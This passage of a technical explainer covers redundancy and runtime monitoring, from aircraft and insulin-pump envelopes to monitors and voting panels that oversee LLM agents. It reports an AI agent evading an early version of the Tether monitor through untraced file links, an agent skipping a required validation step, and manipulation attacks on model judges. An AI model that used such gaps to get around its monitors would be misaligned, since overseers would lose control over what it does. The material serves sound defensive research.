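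In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly and rolled from side to side. The rolling was real, but a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset a data bus. This blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor had followed its requirements exactly, so better verification of the program would not have helped.

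Attempts to suppress false alarms can also go wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel was computing the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

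### Scott Sagan's warning

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons:

- *Common-mode error.* One added element can defeat all the others. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is an example, and a larger force is more likely to include one.
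- *Social shirking.* People make less effort when they think that others will do the job.
- *Overcompensation.* People take greater risks because they believe that the additional protection has made them safer.

Technical systems have similar problems. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that redundant parts need further sensors and switching logic, which can also fail, and that redundancy can make people overconfident. The aviation industry considered the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted only after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud.

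Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but argued that more guards can also make each guard more effective. A larger force may stand and fight when a smaller one, expecting to be outnumbered, might run away. It can also assign two people to every critical task, so that one traitor cannot act alone.

Bunn also showed that the predicted effect of shirking depends on an assumption that nobody had tested. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under each of these assumptions, treating the guards' successes and failures as independent.

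| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slightly more harm than good and six guards are useless, but under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, but he had no data on the effect either. He proposed measuring it in exercises with mock attackers.

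Later work also gave Sagan only partial support. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, where Sagan's paper had appeared, overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished between failures that spread from one element to another and failures with a common external cause, such as the volcanic ash. A failure spread in 1989, when an engine on a DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. A barrier between the parts might stop such fragments, but it would not keep ash out of four engines in the same cloud.

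If the pump's developers test the machine-learning component less carefully because they expect the envelope to catch its mistakes, the component's failure rate might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The bound would then rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per decision, which is no better than with three similar channels. The designer should therefore set a failure-rate target for the component alone and test it with the envelope switched off.

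### Several monitors over one controller

A common combination uses one complex controller and two or more simple monitors, which avoids the cost of developing the complex part several times. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines allow a system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, to combine a Level C controller with a Level A monitor.

A second monitor is useful because the first can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a hardware failure prevents the pump's monitor from blocking a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 cases. The designer adds a second monitor with the same program, lets either one block a dose, and assumes that 10% of each monitor's hardware failures also affect the other. The table shows the resulting overdoses per hour, assuming no sensor errors.

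| Chance that the program is imperfect | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the program has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the second monitor adds almost no protection, because both run the same program. Once the designer has reduced that chance to 1 in 10,000, the second monitor brings the pump comfortably below the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. But it roughly doubles the needless interventions caused by hardware faults. If those interventions are too harmful, three monitors with a two-out-of-three vote are a better choice.

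The monitors should not all depend on the same measurements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends giving monitors different types of input data and running them on different computers, although it says different data will probably provide only some protection. Two sensors of different types may still perform poorly in the same situation.

### Several controllers inside one envelope

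A system that has to keep working can take a vote among redundant controllers and apply an envelope to the result. The vote lets the system continue when one controller breaks, and the envelope limits the harm when all of them make the same mistake. Airliners combine redundant flight computers with flight envelope protection.

The envelope has to check the command the voter outputs. Checking each controller's proposal is not enough, because a voter can turn safe proposals into a dangerous command, as with the three plans for avoiding the fallen tree.

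The envelope also needs some independence from the controllers. On Qantas Flight 72, the protective functions relied on sensor data that the flight computers had processed incorrectly. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as an example of an otherwise diverse system in which sensor processing was a single point of failure.

For the pump, three similar controllers give about 10⁻⁴ overdoses per decision. Adding an envelope check with a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect reduces this to 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just reaches SIL 1 if we ignore sensor errors. A single controller achieves the same rate if the designer can reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, which is probably cheaper than building two more controllers. The extra controllers are worth their cost mainly if the pump must keep delivering insulin after one breaks, for example while the wearer is asleep.

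## Using machine-learning components in machines and vehicles

The pump calculations so far have used a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 decisions for the machine-learning component. Such a rate is harder to justify for a learned component than for ordinary software, because engineers usually have no complete description of correct behaviour to check the component against.

### What changes when a channel is learned

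Developers build a machine-learning component by choosing a type of model and a set of examples, then running an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples closely enough. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists the difficulty of specifying such a component's behaviour as one of seven main challenges for certification.

Developers often use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A training set cannot replace a specification, which covers every possible input, because it contains only a limited set of examples, and dangerous situations are often rare among them.

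Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, still apply to machine-learning components. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the methods still apply. If there is a specification but engineers cannot interpret the model's internal workings, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods, such as code inspection, do. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually lacks a specification and is also hard to interpret.

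Learned components also tend to make more errors on inputs unlike their training examples. Suppose the pump's developers trained the dosing component on thousands of wearers' records, none of which included a fever. The component has to extrapolate when a wearer has a fever. A test on other records from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because those records contain no fevers either. Three networks trained on this collection would all lack training on fevers, so shared training data can lead to common-cause failure even if separate teams built the networks.

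Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how strongly the errors of different networks coincide. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied the training data, the design and the starting values. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation of almost 0.6, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

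P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two components each fail on 1% of inputs (p) and their failures have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, both fail on about 0.6% of inputs, 60 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. When p is small, ρ has almost the same effect as β in the beta-factor model.

Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. Gottschalk and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and the tasks were far simpler than driving.

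### Learned control and learned perception

A learned controller selects actions, while a learned perception system detects what is around the machine. An envelope can restrict a learned controller because it relies on a separate measurement of the state, so the pump's check can block a dangerous dose regardless of how the network computed it. The Simplex architecture supervises learned controllers in the same way.

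Suppose the manufacturer replaces the pump's chemical sensor with a neural network that estimates blood sugar from light shone through the skin. If the network's training data included no skin like this wearer's, its reading may be far too high, and the envelope would then permit an overdose, just as it did with the faulty sensor. The pump needs a second source of observation that does not depend on this network.

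In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that the vehicle's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification during the last five seconds. The car, a Volvo, had the manufacturer's automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. The Volvo system might not have prevented the death, but disabling it removed a separately developed channel.

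*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. Three monitors provided a second source of observation, estimating the same distance using GPS, inertial measurements and a conventional vision program that detects the painted line. The system relied on the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence, and could slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway.

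Cofer's team trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A dirty lens might cause errors in both the network and the vision program at once, but it would not affect the GPS estimate.

This works because other instruments, such as GPS, can measure an aircraft's distance from a painted line. GPS cannot detect pedestrians, so a car needs a second way to detect objects.

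### Mobileye's claim for two perception systems

Mobileye, which developed the RSS safe-distance rules, uses them for driving decisions and uses redundancy for perception. It has built one development car that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and it plans to combine the two systems in its product. Each system builds a complete model of the surroundings, whereas many developers merge the data from all sensors into one model.

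In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, chief executive Amnon Shashua bases the target for perception on human accident rates. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries, or roughly one every 50,000 hours at an assumed average speed of 10 miles per hour. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars, each driving five hours a day, would drive 500,000 hours daily, so it would have an accident every day even if the cars were ten times as safe as human drivers. Shashua therefore wants perception to fail no more than once in 50 million hours, which is at least 1,000 times as good as the human accident rate.

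He compares the two systems to an iPhone and an Android phone carried in the same pocket. The probability that both crash at once is probably the product of their separate probabilities. On this assumption, each perception system could fail once in about 7,100 hours (√50,000,000) and the pair would still meet the target. To be 95% confident of that rate, Mobileye would need about 21,000 hours of testing without a failure, compared with 150 million hours for a single system that had to meet the target alone. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives figures consistent with these, with tens of thousands of hours for each separate system and hundreds of millions for a merged one.

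At that rate, each system alone would fail about seven times as often as human drivers have accidents, so the claim depends on the two systems failing independently. The table uses the beta-factor model to show what happens if they share some failures.

| Share of failures in common | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 50 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 million hours |
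| 1 in 100 | 700,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 71,000 hours |

If the two systems share a tenth of their failures, the pair is only slightly better than a human driver. Testing each system separately cannot show which failures they share. Even if both run on the same roads, a system that fails once in 7,100 hours takes about 70 million hours to fail 10,000 times, so checking whether one failure in 10,000 is shared would take as much driving as the method was meant to avoid.

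Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, so low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. This makes some independence plausible, but it does not show that the overlap is as small as one in 10,000. Heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar together, and an overturned lorry may be unfamiliar to both systems. If both use the same map, an error in it can mislead both.

The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes only that the systems fail together at most c times as often as fully independent systems would. This makes c an upper limit on Bishop's dependency factor, and its value still has to be established. With c at 10, Mobileye's two systems would fail together at most once in 5 million hours. If they shared a tenth of their failures, c would have to be about 700.

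Gottschalk and colleagues did a similar calculation for fatal accidents in Germany. In their most favourable case, a single system needs about 15 billion kilometres of testing without a fatal accident, and labelling the camera images alone would cost more than a trillion euros. Two independent systems would need only about 260,000 kilometres each. But because of the correlations in their experiments, they conclude that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem.

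The two systems can also disagree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish a miss, where the system fails to detect a danger, from a ghost, where it detects a danger that isn't there. If a car brakes whenever any one of three sensors triggers braking, unnecessary braking becomes about three times as common, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025). A majority vote avoids this but does not work for decisions with more than two options, such as which path to steer. Mobileye's newer design therefore has a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, and is meant to fail only if at least two of its subsystems fail.

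### Assurance levels in aviation

Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level from A to E, where A requires the most rigorous development. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) examines whether established designs still work when the complex part is a neural network. The table shows how the levels could be divided for a function that needs level A.

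| Design | Main protection | Learned part | Simple part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | A | None |
| Active-monitor | Against wrong actions | C | Monitor at A |
| Backup | Against missing actions | C | Backup at A |
| Monitor and backup | Against both | C | Both at A |

A single learned channel would have to meet level A on its own. Fenn and colleagues consider this design unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal safety requirements, because there is no agreed way to determine a learned component's failure rate or demonstrate its assurance.

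In the active-monitor design, a simple monitor disconnects the complex function or marks its output as invalid. This suits the insulin pump as long as stopping is safe. In the backup design, a second function takes over when the complex one stops. Conventional practice allows level A for the primary function and level C for the backup, but a learned primary function would be at level C and its backup at level A. The backup design also relies on the primary function detecting its own failure, but a neural network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

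Combining a monitor with a backup addresses both weaknesses, much as the Simplex architecture does. Under current practice, giving the learned part level C inside a level A system depends on three conditions:

- Developers may lower the level only once, so they cannot also claim a reduction for the larger system that contains this one.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the learned part under all operating conditions.
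- No failure of the learned part may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that separating the parts could meet the condition that failures do not spread to the monitor. They are unsure whether a learned function can meet the other two conditions. Detecting every failure is feasible for the pump's controller, because a short formula defines a dangerous dose. It is much harder for a pedestrian detector, because a monitor would have to be a better detector to detect every pedestrian it missed.

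The designer also has to decide where the learned part ends. Most networks receive images that ordinary software has already resized or cleaned up. If the monitor uses those processed images, that software needs level A too, because an error in it could corrupt the input to both the network and the monitor.

A monitor can compare current conditions with those in which the network is known to work. For example, a separate sensor could detect poor visibility and switch off a network trained only in clear weather. This requires the designer to know in advance which conditions degrade the network's performance.

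A small program can also correct some perception errors. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance method in which a network draws a box around each object and a program enlarges the box. A mathematical proof shows how much larger the box must be to contain the whole object, given how inaccurate the boxes were in training. The method cannot help if the network misses the object altogether, because the program then has no box to enlarge.

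### Monitors for a camera that looks for the runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Each monitor accepts or rejects each image.

The *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the system's design range. The *input monitor* measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects values that are extreme compared with those of the training images. The *model monitor* compares values inside the network with those recorded when the network correctly found runways in training. People in machine learning often call both input and model monitors "out-of-distribution" detectors, but Dario and colleagues reserve the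 term for monitors that examine only the input.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from the published results.

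| Monitors in use | Missed errors | False alarms | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together almost halved the number of missed errors, but mostly because they rejected 40.8% of all images. Only about a quarter of the rejected images contained errors. The monitors caught errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. The model monitor had the highest share of justified alarms, at 38%.

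These figures are a partly unfair measure of the operating-conditions monitor, which is supposed to reject images taken outside the agreed conditions even when the network handles them correctly. The monitors were also deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues still conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness, at three levels of severity. With severe noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, so it missed no errors. The model monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of images, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. But with mild frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 27.2% of images, and the input monitor missed most of these errors (22.0% of all images). The researchers therefore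 recommend checking the input first and using the model monitor on the images that pass.

The harm from false alarms depends on how they are spread over time. If the pump's light-based sensor had a monitor that rejected 31% of good readings at random, the pump would skip about three doses an hour and still deliver the other seven. If the same alarms came in a row because the wearer was sweating, they could keep the pump stopped for the full two hours that are safe. A designer should therefore measure the longest run of false alarms as well as their overall rate.

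### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Dario and colleagues cite its recommendations that developers should collect training data that represent the specified operating conditions and monitor for unfamiliar inputs. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, as a first step towards formal rules.

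For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must support their safety argument with evidence about the AI component and its data.

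The general guidance for other industries is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024. Ladkin points out that it contains no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a description of good practice. He also criticises it for describing an AI component as a model that an algorithm uses to make predictions. He argues that this architecture does not fit systems such as the F-15 that NASA flew with a neural network adjusting the control commands directly. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can include requirements.

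A 2024 joint paper by the British, US and Canadian nuclear regulators, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, recommends considering both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) proposes a safeguard in which a conventional system runs in parallel and takes over as the risk increases. A reactor's existing protection system could serve as that conventional system.

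Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, developers may meet the robustness requirement for high-risk AI systems through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not specify how many channels are needed or how independent they must be, so two copies of the same network could count as redundancy without offering much protection. Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a system be able, where appropriate, to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

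Article 14(5) applies redundancy to human verification. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule works like a two-out-of-two vote, although both people may make the same mistake if they examine the same blurred photograph.

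The EU has postponed these obligations. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but legislators have to take them into account when they write the rules for those sectors, which is one reason for EASA's proposal.

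## Overseeing AI agents that act through software

The insulin pump's manufacturer might use an AI agent to answer wearers' questions. An *AI agent* is a language model that acts by calling software tools over many steps. The manufacturer's agent can read wearers' records, search the web, send emails and order spare parts. It can take a wrong action, such as emailing one wearer's readings to a stranger, or fail to take a necessary one, such as answering an urgent question.

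A designer can have several models judge the agent's proposed actions by majority vote, or have a program outside the model check every tool call against an operating envelope. The envelope depends on the system state, which here is mostly a record of what the agent has read and done.

### The effective number of voters

Two models rarely write the same email, so a vote works better on a question with few possible answers, such as whether to send a particular email. The vote is less useful the more strongly the models' errors are correlated.

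Suppose n models answer the question, each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of the n errors then has variance

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first term in the brackets adds up the models' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between them. For m independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

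m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, all n votes count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, and adding models cannot raise it above that value. The beta factor limits redundant channels in a similar way.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent voters, and adding more equally correlated models cannot raise that number above 1.3.

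Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise. But this correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so all three errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast adds 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though the forecasters have nothing in common. The figure of 1.2 voters correctly shows how little averaging reduces the total error, but it is weak evidence of shared misconceptions. Questions with a definite right answer provide better evidence.

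### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

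Models may choose the same wrong answer partly because some wrong options seem more plausible than others, which would affect people too. Whatever the reason, models that give the same wrong answer can form a majority in a vote.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Picking the best model from each of three companies therefore doesn't provide three independent channels. Coding agents from different companies likewise made the same mistake in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

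Shared errors also affect models that judge other models' work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Without an answer key, nine models judged 39 models' answers to exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After Goel and colleagues allowed for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

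One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet when the same questions were multiple-choice, the small Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer itself. In their data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

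A checker is less useful when it shares the agent's misconceptions, and the loss can be calculated. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that if a checker accepts a share β of right proposals and a share α of wrong ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by β/α. (This β is unrelated to the beta factor.) Suppose the support agent's proposals are right nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1). A checker that accepts 95% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones raises the odds to 85.5 to 1, so about 99% of accepted proposals are right. If the checker shares the agent's misconceptions and accepts 60% of its wrong proposals, only about 93% of accepted proposals are right, compared with 90% without any checker.

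### When a panel of models helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On questions that several models got wrong, on average 87% of those models chose the same wrong option.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote did better than 11 of them. Their conclusion that voting does not help is therefore true only in comparison with the best models. A designer can gain from a vote unless they know which model is best for the task, in which case they should use that model.

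The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they attribute the gap between this figure and the vote's accuracy to correlated errors. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the panel knew the answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, from five small models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent voters.

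Counting each vote as separate evidence can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. For one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. They found a significant preference in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. For mathematics questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

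The table compares several panels on two sets of response pairs. The frontier models are large commercial models. The correlation and effective number are for the first set, RewardBench.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective voters | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
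| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the five small models to the six frontier models improved the vote on both RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The three-model frontier panel still did best on RewardBench, although its effective number of voters was only 1.4. The mixed panel was the most accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the GPT, Claude and Grok models were already right about 71% of the time individually. The effective number measures how much the votes overlap, not how accurate they are, so a designer cannot choose a panel by that number alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing voting methods on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

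Mixed panels can also be harder to manipulate than a single judge. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that a committee of seven different models reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts from 73.8% to 19.3%. The first figure comes from the most vulnerable single model, so the gain over a less vulnerable model would be smaller.

### A policy that depends on the past

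The support agent needs to read private records and send emails, but it should not send the contents of a record to an outsider. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain why common controls cannot enforce such a rule:

- Instructions in the prompt make a violation less likely but cannot block it.
- Access permissions can forbid all emails, but they usually take no account of what the agent did earlier.
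- Checks in the agent's own code offer little protection if the agent can write code that bypasses them.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose a program outside the agent that evaluates each proposed action together with the steps that led to it. Such a program enforces a *stateful policy*, a rule that permits or forbids an action depending on what has happened before.

The rule "no outside messages after reading private records" needs only two states. The agent starts in the clear state.

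| State | Read a private record | Email a colleague | Email an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow and switch to exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Allow | Block |

Suppose the agent emails a parts supplier, reads a wearer's record and then tries to send the supplier the same email again. The program allows the first email but blocks the second, because reading the record changed the state from clear to exposed. No action changes it back, so the program blocks every later email to an outsider.

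This policy is too strict for a support agent, because the agent could never answer a wearer's questions about their own readings. In a better version, the state is the set of wearers whose records the agent has read, and the agent can email a wearer only if nobody else is in the set. After reading Anna's record, the agent can email Anna but not Ben, and once it has also read Ben's record, it can email neither.

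The agent would soon be unable to email anyone, so it needs a new session for each request. Each new session must also erase the agent's memory. If the program resets its state while the agent's memory still contains Anna's readings, the policy fails in the same way as a pump that has lost its record of active insulin.

The agent could also save Anna's readings in a file and open that file in a later session. To prevent this, the policy has to track the data as well as the agent.

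### Tracking data through a computer

Tracking data is hard when an agent types commands into a terminal, because a single command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor that finds out what a command does by running it in isolation:

1. The monitor runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds back any outgoing network request.
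2. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. It checks these actions against the policy.
4. If the policy allows all of them, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Every file has a sensitivity label, which the monitor passes on when the agent copies the file. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label.

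If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first. This makes Tether less likely to miss a transfer but causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it, so Tether may block the agent's later actions.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command.

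| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether's false alarm rate was 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Giving the language model the same policy reduced its false alarms but not the number of attacks it missed, partly because the model applied the list of approved servers inconsistently.

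The 100% figure applies only to runs in which Tether could model every action. The researchers also used runs from the benchmarks to refine the policy, so the results do not show how well the policy would work on new tasks. Even if the 344 attacks were a representative sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence.

Sistla and colleagues also proved that their policy has certain properties in runs of any length, such as keeping secret data out of the agent's working memory. The proofs assume that the translation in step 2 is correct. When another AI agent tried to get around an early version of Tether, it succeeded 40% of the time because the monitor failed to trace some operations, such as a type of link between files. Like an aircraft with a faulty sensor, the early version measured the state incorrectly. After repairs, the success rate fell to zero in a test with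 ten tasks.

A false alarm rate of 4.7% also means that most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 runs is an attack, then out of 100,000 runs Tether would block 100 attacks and about 4,700 harmless runs, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

### Rules about the order of steps

Some policies require an agent to complete one step before starting another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe an agent that processes video from a moving car. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses this estimate to find moving objects. The policy requires the agent to validate the estimate before the second tool uses it. In one run, the agent skipped the validation, but the final output still passed its format check because that check did not cover the estimate.

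Each call in this run was acceptable by itself, but the agent broke the rules by never validating the estimate. VIGIL checks each new call against the whole run so far, so it can block the second tool until the agent has done this. In 152 runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. VIGIL records only tool calls, so it can miss what a script does internally, which Tether would trace.

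A rule can also require a later step, such as telling a wearer the result of a complaint. VIGIL can check such a rule only at the end of the run, when it is too late to block anything. The designer therefore needs a fallback that carries out the missing step or alerts a person.

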